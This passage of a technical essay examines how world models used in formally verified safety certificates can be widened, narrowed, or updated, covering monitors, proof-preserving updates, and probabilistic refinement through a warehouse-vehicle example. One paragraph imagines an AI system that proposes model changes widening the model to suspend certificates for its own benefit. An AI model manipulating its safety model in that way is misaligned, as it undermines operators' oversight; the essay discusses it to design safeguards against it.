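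In the wet-floor example, the old model, restated in the new vocabulary, allows braking of 4–6 m/s² on both wet and dry floors. U therefore allows 4–6 m/s² on dry floors and 2.5–6 m/s² on wet ones, and the 12.5 m rule loses its certificate. A 20 m rule passes. A rule of 20 m on wet floors and 12.5 m on dry ones also passes if the vehicle can reliably tell wet floors from dry ones. The later narrowing removes only strong braking on wet floors, so it needs evidence only if a specification like the one for glass is in use.

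The order matters because making the removals first would leave an intermediate model that allows only what O and N have in common. If the old braking range is 4–6 m/s² and the new one is 2.5–3.5 m/s², the two don't overlap, so the intermediate model would allow no braking rate and every controller would be vacuously safe in it.

Modellers can build U as a union of complete runs or step by step, and the choice affects which policies count as safe. Suppose a vehicle tests its brakes at the start of each shift, then uses a gap of 12.5 m if they are strong and 20 m if they are weak. If one model has strong brakes all day and the other has weak brakes all day, this policy is safe under both. It is not safe if the brakes pass the test and weaken at noon. A union of complete runs leaves out this case. A union built step by step includes it, and is the right choice unless there is good reason to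 think that conditions stay fixed during a run. With a step-by-step union, a policy has to be checked against U itself, because separate certificates for O and N are no longer enough.

The procedure also assumes that the old behaviours can be translated into the new terms. When the concepts have changed too much for that, operators can keep both models in force and require a certificate for each. This preserves the idea of probation, though there is no longer a single model U to refine.

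### What if widening leaves nothing certified?

Suppose someone finds ice near a loading door and lowers the possible braking rate in the model to 0.1 m/s². From 10 m/s the vehicle needs 500 m to stop, which is longer than most warehouses. But from 1 m/s it needs only 5 m, so a much slower controller could still be certified. Often the conclusion that no policy is provably safe will hold only for policies with the usual performance.

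If braking might fail entirely, no speed is safe. Operators can then ask for a conditional certificate, valid only while the doors are shut and an inspector has found no ice. The new hazard becomes an explicit assumption that somebody has to check every day. When even that is impossible, the lack of a certificate is accurate information about the system, and the old certificate was falsely reassuring. The gate doesn't help people decide whether to keep the system running, and they may reasonably accept an unproved risk when the alternative is worse.

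Suspending the policy may well be worse, because suspension is itself an action and can cause harm. A warehouse vehicle can usually stop safely, but not in front of a fire exit, and nobody can simply switch off the controller that balances an electricity grid. The natural answer is the backup that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which has its own model and weaker assumptions. For this procedure, the backup needs a certificate before any update arrives, and it must be able to take over from every state in which a suspension could occur.

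Switching to a backup controller cannot prevent every accident. A vehicle that is 15 m from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s when the wet-floor model takes effect may be unable to stop in time under either controller. It was already in danger before the update. A new discovery about the brakes or the floor can also undermine the backup, since both controllers depend on them.

### Who may widen the model?

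Because the procedure lets people widen a model without evidence, it makes the system easy to halt. Anyone with permission to edit the model could suspend every certificate in the warehouse by adding a frictionless floor. A competitor might do this, or a worker who dislikes the vehicles, or an AI system that proposes model changes and would benefit from the stoppage. Operators would also learn to bypass the gate after repeated false alarms.

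Operators could require a little evidence for widening the model, such as one signed measurement that somebody else can reproduce, and could respond to weaker reports with a speed limit rather than a full suspension. Any such threshold will sometimes delay a genuine warning. It would be better to review unconfirmed widenings after a week than to let them expire, because expiry narrows the model, and a week without confirmation is poor evidence that the hazard does not exist. In that review, the burden of proof would still be on whoever wants to remove the behaviour.

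A stronger protection is to keep a second, much wider model as an envelope, containing little more than physical limits and the known properties of the equipment. Every working model, including U, would have to refine this envelope, which would limit how far anyone could widen the model while leaving room for ordinary corrections. A backup certified against the envelope would stay certified through all of those corrections. In the warehouse, the envelope might allow any braking rate above 1 m/s², so that a backup limited to 2 m/s could always stop within 2 m. An edit that introduced a frictionless floor would fail the refinement proof.

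But the gate can also block a correction when the envelope itself is wrong. If the ice by the loading door really does reduce braking to 0.1 m/s², the envelope is wrong, and the gate will reject the correction just as it would reject sabotage. A proof checker can't distinguish the two edits, so people who can inspect the floor have to decide whether to change the envelope.

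## Can a model and its safety proof be updated together?

When a correction fails the refinement check, as the forklift and wet-floor corrections did, the old certificate may no longer apply, and the system then needs a new one. Much of the old proof may still be usable, though. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) proposed changing a model and its proof together in a "verification-preserving model update". This operation takes a model and a script that proves it safe, and returns a new model and a script that proves the new model safe. Unlike retrenchment, which only records how two models differ, it leaves the system with a working certificate.

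### Models that contain the controller

Fulton and Platzer write their models in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix software steps with differential equations. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true in every state the program α can reach. Each model has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

where ctrl is the controller, plant is the physical environment, and the star means that they take turns any number of times. The formula is true if a system that starts in a state satisfying init can never reach an unsafe one. The plant alone corresponds to a world model.

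For the warehouse vehicle, let d be the gap to the obstacle, v the speed and T the longest time between two decisions. The model is then roughly this:

```
init    d ≥ v²/8
ctrl    brake; or keep the same speed, if d − vT ≥ v²/8
plant   the floor picks a braking rate b from 4 to 6 m/s²;
        for at most T seconds, d falls at rate v,
        and v falls at rate b if the vehicle is braking
safe    d ≥ 0
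```

The term v²/8 is the stopping distance at the weakest braking, which is 12.5 m at 10 m/s. If T is 0.1 seconds, the vehicle may keep that speed only if it has at least 13.5 m in which to stop, because it could travel another metre before the next decision.

The proof depends on the invariant d ≥ v²/8, which holds at the start and implies d ≥ 0. During braking, d falls at rate v and v²/8 falls at rate vb/4. Because b is at least 4, v²/8 falls at least as fast as d, so the inequality remains true. When the vehicle keeps its speed, the controller's condition leaves enough distance for the inequality to hold. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can do much of this proof automatically once it is given the invariant. Fulton and Platzer's script for a similar car has three commands, one of which states an invariant of the same form.

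### New proofs instead of refinement

The wet-floor correction lowers the weakest braking from 4 to 2.5 m/s² and fails the refinement check. A verification-preserving update makes the same change in the plant and replaces v²/8 with v²/5 in init, the controller and the invariant. The same proof steps then show that the new model is safe. At 10 m/s, the new controller allows 20 m for stopping. The proof succeeds because the controller has changed along with the plant, whereas a refinement proof has to show that every previously safe controller remains safe.

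The new proof also establishes less. It covers only the property written as "safe", so a limit on braking to protect the load would need a separate proof. It gives no reason to prefer one plant to another. If somebody mistakenly raises the lower braking figure from 4 to 5, the same procedure produces v²/10, a 10 m rule and a valid proof.

Fulton and Platzer describe their updates as preserving the original model's safety properties, but their formal definition requires only that the new script prove the new formula. It does not require "safe" to keep its meaning or the old and new plants to be related. As a condition for accepting a new world model, the definition therefore adds nothing to running the verifier again. The benefit of their updates is that the new proof takes much less work.

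### The library of updates

The simplest update in Fulton and Platzer's library fills in a parameter. A model may start with a symbol B for the braking rate and a proof that works for every positive B. Once engineers have measured the brakes, the update replaces B with the measured rate in both the model and the proof script. An automatic version detects which variables are parameters.

Another update replaces a worst-case bound with a tighter one taken from a series expansion, and adds a proof step showing that the new bound holds. Suppose the vehicle brakes on a downward ramp whose angle θ is at most 0.05 radians. Gravity reduces the braking by g sin θ. The crude bound sin θ ≤ 1 allows a reduction of 9.8 m/s², which would leave no usable braking, while sin θ ≤ θ limits the reduction to 0.49 m/s². If the model already contained the sine, the environment's behaviours stay the same and only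 the controller becomes less cautious.

A disturbance update adds a noise term to the equations, tightens the controller's conditions to allow for the noise, and adjusts the proof. If the noise can be zero, every old behaviour remains possible, so the update is a widening.

The library can also set a stationary obstacle moving in a circle. The controller must stay clear of the whole circle, and the proof gains steps showing that the obstacle stays on it. The equations for this motion are x′ = −y and y′ = x, where the prime means rate of change. The paper prints the second as y′ = −x, which would make the path a hyperbola, and the theorem prover would reject the proof. Although this update adds a hazard, the new model is incomparable with the old one, because the obstacle can no longer stand still.

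Fulton and Platzer describe the most ambitious update, which starts from recorded data and a safety requirement instead of an earlier model. It searches exhaustively for differential equations that fit the data, then calculates a safe controller and produces a proof. It works for a subset of linear equations. The resulting model is readable, unlike the weights of a neural network. Fulton and Platzer consider this important because engineers must understand a model to know what its proof guarantees. But equations that fit past data may exclude behaviour that nobody has recorded.

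Fulton and Platzer do not compare the environment's behaviours before and after each update. Doing so gives this classification:

| Update | Effect on the environment's behaviours | Result at an ordinary refinement gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a parameter | Narrowing | Accepted |
| Use a closer bound | None, or narrowing if the environment could choose any value up to the old bound | Accepted |
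| Add a disturbance | Widening | Rejected |
| Make an obstacle move | Incomparable | Rejected |
| Learn linear dynamics | Usually incomparable with any existing model | Usually rejected |

### Acting while several models are possible

These updates can produce many candidate models before anyone knows which is right. Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm, called model update learning, keeps the system safe under all of them and discards candidates as evidence arrives. It relies on two monitors for each model, which a tool called ModelPlex derives from the formula with a proof of their correctness:

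- The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action, and returns true only if ctrl allows that action.
- The model monitor takes a state, an action and the state that followed, and returns true only if the model allows that step.

For instance, if the vehicle brakes from 10 m/s for 0.1 seconds, its speed should fall to between 9.4 and 9.6 m/s. If its speed is 9.75 m/s instead, it braked at only 2.5 m/s², so the model monitor returns false.

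The algorithm starts with a finite set of models, each with a safety proof, and repeats these steps:

1. Discard every candidate whose model monitor returns false for the latest step.
2. Find the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining candidates allow.
3. Let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, choose one of those actions.

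Suppose a dry-floor candidate allows braking of 4–6 m/s² and a wet-floor candidate allows 2.5–3.5 m/s². While both remain, the vehicle must start braking with at least 20 m left (again ignoring reaction time). If it brakes briefly with 30 m left and measures 5 m/s², the algorithm discards the wet-floor candidate and the vehicle can use the 12.5 m rule. This amounts to widening before narrowing, because the candidates together serve as the wide model and the algorithm removes one only when an observation contradicts it.

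A variant of the algorithm seeks out such experiments by choosing, with some probability at each step, an action that would distinguish between candidate models. Fulton and Platzer prove that a wrong candidate is eliminated with probability approaching 1 if every state offers an action that is safe under all candidates and would refute it. They also give an example where this condition fails, in which a controller sets x to 0 or 1 once, after which x grows at rate 0, 5 or x, depending on the model. Setting x to 1 distinguishes all three models, but after setting x to 0 the controller can never distinguish rate 0 from rate x, because x stays at 0 under both and cannot be reset.

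### What the safety theorem assumes

By the theorem, the system never reaches an unsafe state if one of the initial candidates is accurate. A candidate is accurate if it has a safety proof and its plant allows every real response to the actions its controller permits. The theorem therefore still requires coverage, but from only one candidate.

The accurate model's monitor never returns false, so the algorithm never discards that model. At each step, therefore, the model's controller allows the action taken, its plant allows the real response, and its safety proof implies that the next state is safe.

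The first part of this argument needs an exact monitor, which returns true for everything the model allows and false for everything it rules out. Fulton and Platzer's definition requires only the second property, but the proof uses both. In an earlier overview, *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer mention that some ModelPlex monitors are conservative and raise false alarms. Here a false alarm would permanently discard the accurate model. A faulty speedometer could do the same, since a reading only 0.2 m/s too high would refute the dry-floor candidate when the brakes were achieving 5 m/s².

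The accurate candidate must also stay accurate for the whole run. If one aisle is dry and the next is wet, neither the dry-floor nor the wet-floor candidate qualifies, and a good measurement in the first aisle rules out the wet-floor candidate, which is needed for protection in the second. Adding a candidate that allows anything from 2.5 to 6 m/s² would solve this, but no measurement within that range can refute it, so the vehicle would always have to follow the 20 m rule. Designers have to decide how much change during a run to allow for, and any allowance limits what the system can gain from learning.

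*Safe AI for CPS* relaxes the assumption by letting designers apply the library's updates repeatedly, so the accurate model only has to be reachable from an initial one through some sequence of updates. With a library of five updates, sequences of up to three produce as many as 156 candidates from a single model. A larger set is more likely to contain an accurate model, but the algorithm also needs every state to have at least one action that all the candidates permit, and such an action becomes harder to find as the set grows.

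If no candidate model is accurate, observation may eventually refute them all. Step 2 of the published algorithm then allows every action, because no models remain to check it against. The system would lose its safety restrictions just when it had entered a situation its designers did not understand. Fulton and Platzer suggest using an unverified model as a last resort. For a warehouse vehicle, a backup controller with weaker assumptions seems a better choice.

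### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car in front. An unknown factor p multiplied the acceleration the controller requested, so if p were 0.8, a request for 5 m/s² would produce only 4 m/s². They used the disturbance update to put p into the equations and parameter instantiation to let the system determine its value. Training ran for 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, with a random p held constant within each episode.

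They compared the results with justified speculative control, a method they had introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). It uses a single model and restricts the agent's actions only while observations fit that model. Otherwise, the agent may take any action and earns reward for returning to situations the model describes. Over the 1,000 episodes, model update learning had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control, and it earned more reward.

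The theorem predicts no crashes here, since the experiment assumed that the true model was among the candidates. The experiment therefore shows that the implementation worked and that the algorithm could still learn under its restrictions, but not how often designers will include an accurate model in practice. The earlier method also had a harder task because it had no candidates for different values of p.

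The implementation also had gaps. The simulation replaced continuous motion with conservative discrete steps, and Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from generated C code into Python. A verified method for turning models into executable code already existed, but they chose a Python prototype for convenience.

In a second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of candidates between the two tasks. This widening update is safe only if the car finishes the first task in a state from which every restored candidate's controller can keep it safe. A warehouse vehicle 13 m from an obstacle would not meet this condition if the wet-floor candidate were restored.

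### Later work

A finite list of models is a crude way to represent a quantity that could take any value in a range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one proof that holds for every value of the unknown quantities. The controller uses bounds on these values, which the system can tighten while running without a new safety proof. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The controller assumes the weakest braking consistent with the current bounds, so it can brake later as the bounds tighten.

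Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds only enlarge the set of states that count as safe, so learning never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. They also treat measurements as noisy and use statistical inference, so the guarantee is probabilistic and a bad reading does not immediately rule out the true value. Each run-time update narrows a family of models that designers have already proved safe, but that family has to contain the real system. If θ fell as the brakes wore out, it would no longer be the constant that the proof assumes, and the system could not loosen a bound to account for the change.

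For quantities that vary from place to place, such as the slope of a track, the method assumes a limit on how fast their effect can change with position, and loosens the bound as the train moves away from the measured point. If braking on a warehouse floor could change by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre, a precise measurement of 5 m/s² would justify assuming braking of at least 4 m/s² for the next 10 m. This would handle gradual changes between aisles, but not an oil patch, where braking changes abruptly at the edge.

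Platzer has also returned to refinement. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use an extension of differential dynamic logic in which α ≤ β is itself a formula, meaning that every state α can reach is one that β can reach. One of its axioms is

α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ)

so a proof about β carries over to α. Their aim is to avoid rechecking a whole system after every change, and they show that it is often enough to prove refinement for the part that changed, sometimes under conditions that hold only at that point in the program. KeYmaera X's core now supports the logic, so the same tool could first try to transfer an old proof by refinement and construct a new one only if that fails.

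A gate built on this should treat ctrl and plant separately, because the axiom applies equally to both but only a refinement of plant needs evidence about the world.

Prebet and Platzer also show how an apparently harmless addition can change a model. Suppose somebody adds a new variable x, a test that aborts the run unless x is 0, and an instruction that then sets x to 1. If this code runs once, with x starting at 0, it doesn't affect the rest of the program. Inside a loop, it aborts every run on the second pass. A world model with this addition would describe only one control cycle, so any claim about later cycles would be trivially true. The model would still pass a refinement check that ignored x, because the addition only removes behaviours.

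### Changing a model until it satisfies a formula

*CTL Model Update for System Modifications* (Zhang and Ding, 2008) presents an algorithm that changes a model as little as possible to make it satisfy a desired property, written as a formula. The system is represented as a Kripke model, which consists of states, transitions between them, and labels recording which statements are true in each state. The algorithm can add or remove a transition, change a state's labels, add a state, or remove a state that has no transitions. One repair is closer to the original than another if, for each type of operation, its changes form a subset of the other's.

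Computation tree logic (CTL) is a branching-time logic in which AG p means that p is true in every state on every path. In Zhang and Ding's example, p is true in the initial state s₀ but false in s₁ and s₂. AG p fails because s₀ has transitions to all three states. One repair relabels s₁ and s₂ so that p is true in them, and another deletes the transitions from s₀ to them.

This is a sensible way to repair a design. Zhang and Ding apply it to a microwave oven and a file system, and an engineer can implement a deleted transition in the oven by building an interlock that prevents it. But if the model describes a warehouse and p means "no collision", the first repair relabels collisions as something else, and the second removes them from the model without preventing them in the warehouse. A refinement gate would catch the relabelling if the abstraction relation required p to mean the same in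 both models. It would accept the deletion, which only removes behaviours. A check for new deadlocks would not catch the deletion either, because s₀ still has its transition to itself.

Zhang and Ding prove that their method satisfies eight standard postulates of belief update, the study of how to revise a description when the world changes. The first postulate is that the new statement must be true after the update. This is right for a report, such as "braking on a wet floor can fall to 2.5 m/s²", but the algorithm wrongly treats a requirement, such as "the vehicle never hits anything", in the same way.

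Fulton and Platzer's library mostly avoids this mistake by updating the plant before deriving the controller. Updates to the plant come from data or from a designer's idea of how the world might differ. The controller is then derived from the plant and the safety requirement, so the requirement affects only the controller. Reviewers of a world model can follow the same rule by rejecting any change to the plant whose only justification is that it makes a proof succeed.

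## What does refinement mean for a probabilistic world model?

The braking model allows some braking rates and rules out others. Other world models need probabilities, because engineers can make some accidents rare but not impossible. Suppose the vehicle, under a fixed controller, hits something with probability 0.0001 in each step, whatever happened in earlier steps. The specification limits the risk of a collision to 10% over 1,000 steps. The risk is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the vehicle meets the specification.

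Suppose somebody replaces 0.0001 with 0.00006. The risk falls to 5.8%, but the new model does not refine the old one. Each model allows exactly one probability distribution over what happens next, and the two distributions differ, so neither model's set of behaviours contains the other's.

The model with fewer collisions still does not count as a refinement. Making one event less likely makes its opposite more likely, and whether that is desirable depends on the event. A lower probability is better for a collision but worse for a worker noticing the vehicle. A relation that protects certificates for every specification therefore cannot allow probabilities to change in either direction, so between models with exact probabilities it allows only changes of description.

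### Sets of distributions

Sets of distributions restore a useful order because one set can contain another, and any bound that holds throughout the larger set also holds throughout the smaller one. The world models of Dalrymple and colleagues already return sets. These may be "credal sets", which are sets of probability distributions that represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

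The standard setting for refinement of a probabilistic world model is a Markov decision process. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) uses a version in which each state has a finite list of distributions over the next state. An imaginary opponent called a scheduler picks one distribution at each step, and a specification holds only if it holds for every scheduler. With the controller fixed, the scheduler represents whatever the modellers don't know about the environment.

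Probabilistic simulation then works much like ordinary simulation. Suppose a new state s corresponds to an old state t. The relation requires the following:

- The states s and t have the same labels, such as "collision".
- For every distribution μ that the new model allows in s, the old model allows some distribution ν in t such that μ(A) ≤ ν(A) for every closed set A.

A set is closed if, whenever it contains a state, it also contains every state to which that state corresponds. This condition makes the gate add probabilities. Suppose the old model has one kind of collision, with probability at most 0.0001, and the new model distinguishes collisions with pallets from collisions with people, each with probability at most 0.00006. Each new limit is below the old one, but the set containing all three kinds of collision is closed. The new model can give this set a probability of 0.00012, which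 exceeds the old limit, so the update fails.

Chadha and Viswanathan prove that, under simulation, certain formulas true of the old model are also true of the new one. The formulas belong to PCTL, a probabilistic version of computation tree logic that Dalrymple and colleagues list as a possible specification language. They include limits such as "the probability of ever reaching a collision is at most 0.1". Statements that *some* scheduler reaches a state with high probability carry over only from the new model to the old, so they can be true before an update and false after it.

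Chadha and Viswanathan's definition allows the probabilities in a distribution to add up to less than 1, with the missing part representing runs that stop. A new model could therefore drop half of all outcomes and still pass as a refinement, even though a guarantee such as "the load arrives with probability at least 0.95" would be lost. A gate using this definition should also require every distribution to add up to 1.

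A gate could also compare whole runs instead of single steps. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2015) says that one model refines another if, for every strategy for the first, some strategy for the second gives each sequence of labels the same probability. No algorithm can decide in general whether this holds.

### Interval models

Modellers often describe a set of distributions by giving a range for each probability. *Parametric Verification* (2019) defines an interval Markov chain as a model with an interval of probabilities for each possible transition between states. It represents every ordinary Markov chain that satisfies the intervals. *Towards Refinement and Generalization of Reliability Models Based on Component States* (2019) points out that refinement can therefore apply directly to interval models. The new model refines the old one if every chain that satisfies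 the new one also satisfies the old one. If both models have the same states, it is enough for each new interval to lie inside the corresponding old one.

However, an interval can mean two things. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes a fixed but unknown probability from one that an adversary chooses again on every visit to the state. Suppose a worker steps into the aisle with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 each time the vehicle passes, and we want the probability that he does so on the first of two passes but not the second. If the probability is a fixed number x, the answer is x(1 − x), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25. If it can change between passes, the answer can be anything from 0.16 to 0.36.

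*Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves that every chain that satisfies the fixed reading also satisfies the changing one, but not conversely. Moving from the changing reading to the fixed one is therefore a narrowing update, and moving back is a widening one. Neither update changes the intervals, so a gate that compared only the intervals would accept both updates.

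### A 10% limit over 1,000 steps

For the vehicle's collision limit, both readings give the same worst case, in which the risk is at the top of its range at every step. Suppose the old model allows a per-step risk between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and compare three possible updates:

| Per-step risk | Inside the old range? | Worst case over 1,000 steps | Does a refinement gate accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
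| 0.00001 to 0.0001 (old) | – | 9.5% | – |
| 0.00002 to 0.00006 | Yes | 5.8% | Yes |
| 0.00008 to 0.00015 | No | 13.9% | No |
| 0.000005 to 0.00008 | No | 7.7% | No |

The range 0.00002–0.00006 refines the old one, so the certificate carries over without a new calculation. As with braking, the narrower model also permits more. It permits longer runs, with the maximum under the 10% limit rising from 1,053 steps to 1,755. If the true risk is still 0.0001, a run of 1,755 steps has a 16% risk of collision.

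With the range 0.00008–0.00015, both the refinement proof and the certificate fail. If the new figures are right, the system needs this correction. Under the procedure of widening before narrowing, the range 0.00001–0.00015 takes effect and operators have to suspend 1,000-step runs, but they could still certify runs of up to 702 steps.

Rejecting the range 0.000005–0.00008 is a false alarm. The worst case has improved, and the proof fails only because the lower bound has dropped. If the specifications only limit the probability of collisions, the gate can compare just the upper bounds.

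### Probabilistic programs

Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan developed a refinement theory for pGCL, their language for programs that contain both random and demonic choices. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) describes pGCL's underlying models as essentially Markov decision processes, and notes that combining the two kinds of choice makes it easy to write "with probability between" two figures.

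The theory replaces the postcondition with a post-expectation X, which assigns a number to each final state. The weakest pre-expectation wp(S, X) is the average value of X that program S guarantees from a given starting state, whatever the demonic choices. If X is 1 when there has been no collision and 0 otherwise, wp(S, X) is the guaranteed probability of avoiding a collision.

*Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) assigns a demonic choice the smaller of its two branches' values and a random choice their average, weighted by probability. It evaluates a sequence backwards from the end. If each step in the warehouse is a demonic choice between collision risks of 0.00001 and 0.0001, the guaranteed probability of surviving one step is the smaller of 0.99999 and 0.9999. Working backwards through 1,000 steps gives 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905,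 so the collision risk is again 9.5%.

Program T refines program S if, for every non-negative X,

wp(S, X) ≤ wp(T, X)

This is the earlier definition of refinement with "at most" in place of "implies". It accepts some updates that Chadha and Viswanathan's simulation rejects. Suppose the old model lists only the risks 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the new model has a risk of 0.00005. Simulation fails because the new distribution matches neither of the old ones. But the new average of X always lies between the two old averages, so it is never below the smaller one, and refinement of programs holds. A gate should probably follow McIver and Morgan here, since no guaranteed average can get worse.

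In the same theory, replacing a demonic choice with a random one is always a refinement. *A Specification Logic for Programs in the Probabilistic Guarded Command Language* (2022) gives an example in which a non-deterministic assignment is less informative than a probabilistic one. If the old model leaves open whether a worker steps out, the new model can assign that a probability of 0.001, or 0.000001, and pass the gate. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to leave human behaviour open because nobody has good grounds for such numbers, but a refinement proof does not require any. Once the model contains 0.001, a correction to 0.002 would fail the gate.

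Refinement also depends on the order of choices. *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (2020) gives an example with two coins, one set at random and the other demonically. The guaranteed probability that they end up equal is 0 if the demonic choice comes after a fair toss, because it can always make the coins differ, and ½ if it comes before. So moving the environment's choice ahead of a random event is a narrowing update, because the environment can no longer react to the result. In the warehouse, such an update might replace a model in which workers see which way the vehicle turns with one in which they don't.

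### Sound abstraction

Dalrymple and colleagues have a definition of their own that resembles refinement. Among their more ambitious proposals are world models that people have formally verified as "sound abstractions" of physical laws. A footnote defines the term. Let X be a set of detailed states, with dynamics f that give each state a distribution over the next detailed state. Let A be a set of abstract states with dynamics g of the same kind. An abstraction relation a assigns to each detailed state the set of abstract states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

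f ∘ a ≼ a ∘ g

The formula has to be read from left to right, because the functions cannot be composed in the other order. On the left, the detailed system takes a step and the function a translates the result into abstract terms. On the right, a translates the present state and the abstract system then takes a step. The inequality requires every possible result on the left to be possible on the right, so the abstract model's predictions include whatever the detailed system can do.

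If f describes the physical world, the inequality expresses coverage. If f is a new world model and g is the old one, the same inequality means the new model refines the old. Dalrymple and colleagues intend the comparison with the physical world, so their definition supports requiring models to cover reality, but not requiring each model to refine its predecessor.

The definition leaves several things open, most importantly the meaning of ≼. The left side is a distribution over sets of abstract states, and the right side is a set of distributions over abstract states, so one has to be converted before they can be compared. A natural method is to pick one abstract state for each possible outcome from that outcome's set, which gives a distribution over abstract states, and to collect the distributions from all possible choices.

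The definition also needs an order on sets. If every distribution on the left must also be on the right, the abstract model covers the detailed one. The opposite inclusion would let the abstract model leave out collisions, and requiring both inclusions would make the two sides equal. Theorists have used both the Smyth order, which requires matches in one direction, and the Egli–Milner order, which requires them in both. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that a model McIver and Morgan published in 2001 used Egli–Milner for the fixed points that define the meaning of loops.

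The abstract dynamics g also return a single distribution, which is too strict for most abstractions. Suppose the risk of collision is 0.0001 per step on wet floors and 0.00002 on dry ones, and the abstract model has one state for both. No single probability is right for both floors, but a range from 0.00002 to 0.0001 includes both risks. So g should return a set of distributions, as world models do in the appendix to the same paper.

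Finally, f and g do not take actions as inputs. A definition of refinement for world models must also specify how the controller's actions in one model correspond to those in the other, and alternating simulation and feedback refinement differ on this. The footnote also does not require an abstract state labelled "safe" to describe only safe detailed states.

### Approximate simulation

Measured probabilities are rarely exact, so a gate might accept a new model that nearly matches the old one. *Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) defines a relation with two tolerances. The output error ε limits the difference between the two models' outputs, such as their predicted distances to an obstacle. The probability error δ limits how often the match may fail.

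In their models all the open choices belong to the controller, so the relation resembles alternating simulation. Whenever a new state corresponds to an old one, it requires that:

- their outputs differ by at most ε;
- for every action in the old model, there is an action in the new model, possibly chosen at random, such that the next states can be paired off and correspond with probability at least 1 − δ.

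Pairing off means constructing a joint distribution that agrees with each model's probabilities. The initial states must also correspond with probability at least 1 − δ.

For every controller of the old model there is then a controller of the new one that satisfies

P_old(A shrunk by ε) − γ ≤ P_new(A) ≤ P_old(A expanded by ε) + γ

where A is any set of output sequences over N steps and γ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(N+1). Suppose ε is 0.5 m and the new vehicle must not touch an obstacle. The verifier can show that the old model keeps the vehicle more than 0.5 m away with some probability, and then subtract γ.

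If both tolerances are zero, the two controlled systems give every event the same probability, though the models themselves may differ. Haesaert and colleagues give an example in which the new system has less random noise than the old one but an extra input. A controller can use that input to add noise until the two match, but it could not remove noise if the new system had more.

They test the approximate relation on a model of an office building with two heated zones. The detailed model includes random disturbances and the outside temperature, which the simple model omits. Allowing a larger output error reduces the probability error, and they choose ε = 0.16 degrees and δ = 0.073. In a simulated run of 200 steps, the difference exceeded 0.16 degrees 4 times, against a bound of about 15. But by the formula above, γ passes one half after nine steps, so the bound on a whole run soon becomes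 useless. Their controller resets the simple model whenever the difference exceeds 0.16 degrees. This is adequate when an error only makes a room too warm for a short time, but a reset can't undo harm such as a vehicle hitting someone.

### How errors add up

Exact refinement can be repeated indefinitely without adding error, but each approximate simulation step adds to the error bounds. Haesaert and colleagues prove that if one model approximates a second with errors ε₁ and δ₁, and the second approximates a third with errors ε₂ and δ₂, then the first approximates the third with errors ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂.

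Suppose each update to the vehicle's model has no output error and a probability error of 0.00001 per step. Over a run of 1,000 steps, each update adds about one percentage point to the bound on the risk of collision. After ten updates, the total error is 0.0001 per step, or 9.5% over the run, which is almost the whole 10% limit before the vehicle's own risk is counted. Only four updates would fit within the limit if the original certificate gave a risk of 5.8%, and none would if it gave 9.5%.

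If a gate checks each update separately against a fixed tolerance, many small updates can add up to an arbitrarily large change in the model. The gate should keep a running total of the error for each certificate, and the verifier should recheck the policy when the total reaches the limit. Comparing each new model directly with the one originally certified can also help. If the risk in the model goes from 0.00005 to 0.00006 and back again, the running total is 0.00002, but the direct comparison gives 0.

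Adding a tolerance to exact probabilities does not solve the general problem of direction either. It loosens equality without providing an order, because an error of δ is allowed whether it makes collisions more likely or less likely. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) studies a symmetric relation of this kind with two tolerances, and proves that it becomes exact equivalence when both are zero.

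### Bayesian updating

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning world models by Bayesian inference. The learner assigns each candidate theory a prior probability and revises it to a posterior probability as data arrive. Bayesian inference is a principled way to learn, but the models it produces do not in general refine one another.

Suppose engineers drive the vehicle round a test track with foam obstacles. Their prior treats every per-step collision probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 30,000 steps without a collision, the posterior gives a 95% probability that the per-step risk is below 0.0001. One collision in the next 1,000 steps raises the 95% limit to 0.000153. The new range extends beyond the old one even though nobody has made a mistake, and the worst-case probability of a collision over 1,000 steps rises from 9.5% to 14.2%.

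Evidence that the vehicle is safer can also break the nesting. Suppose the engineers use the central 95% range, which leaves out 2.5% at each end. After 30,000 clean steps, the range runs from 0.0000008 to 0.000123. After 30,000 more, both ends have halved, to 0.0000004 and 0.000061. A refinement gate would reject this update because the new range starts below the old one, even though the vehicle now looks safer.

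Averaging over the whole posterior instead of choosing a range doesn't help either. In the example with one collision, the average risk over the next 1,000 steps rises from 3.2% to 6.2%. Each average comes from a model with exact probabilities, so neither model refines the other. If the specification limits the average risk to 10%, it still holds, but proving this requires a new calculation.

Bayesian updating never gives a non-zero density to a theory that the prior excluded, so the set of theories with non-zero density after an update is always contained in the set before it. But this set is almost useless here, because it includes every collision risk strictly between 0 and 1 however long the tests go on. The worst case is therefore still a nearly certain collision.

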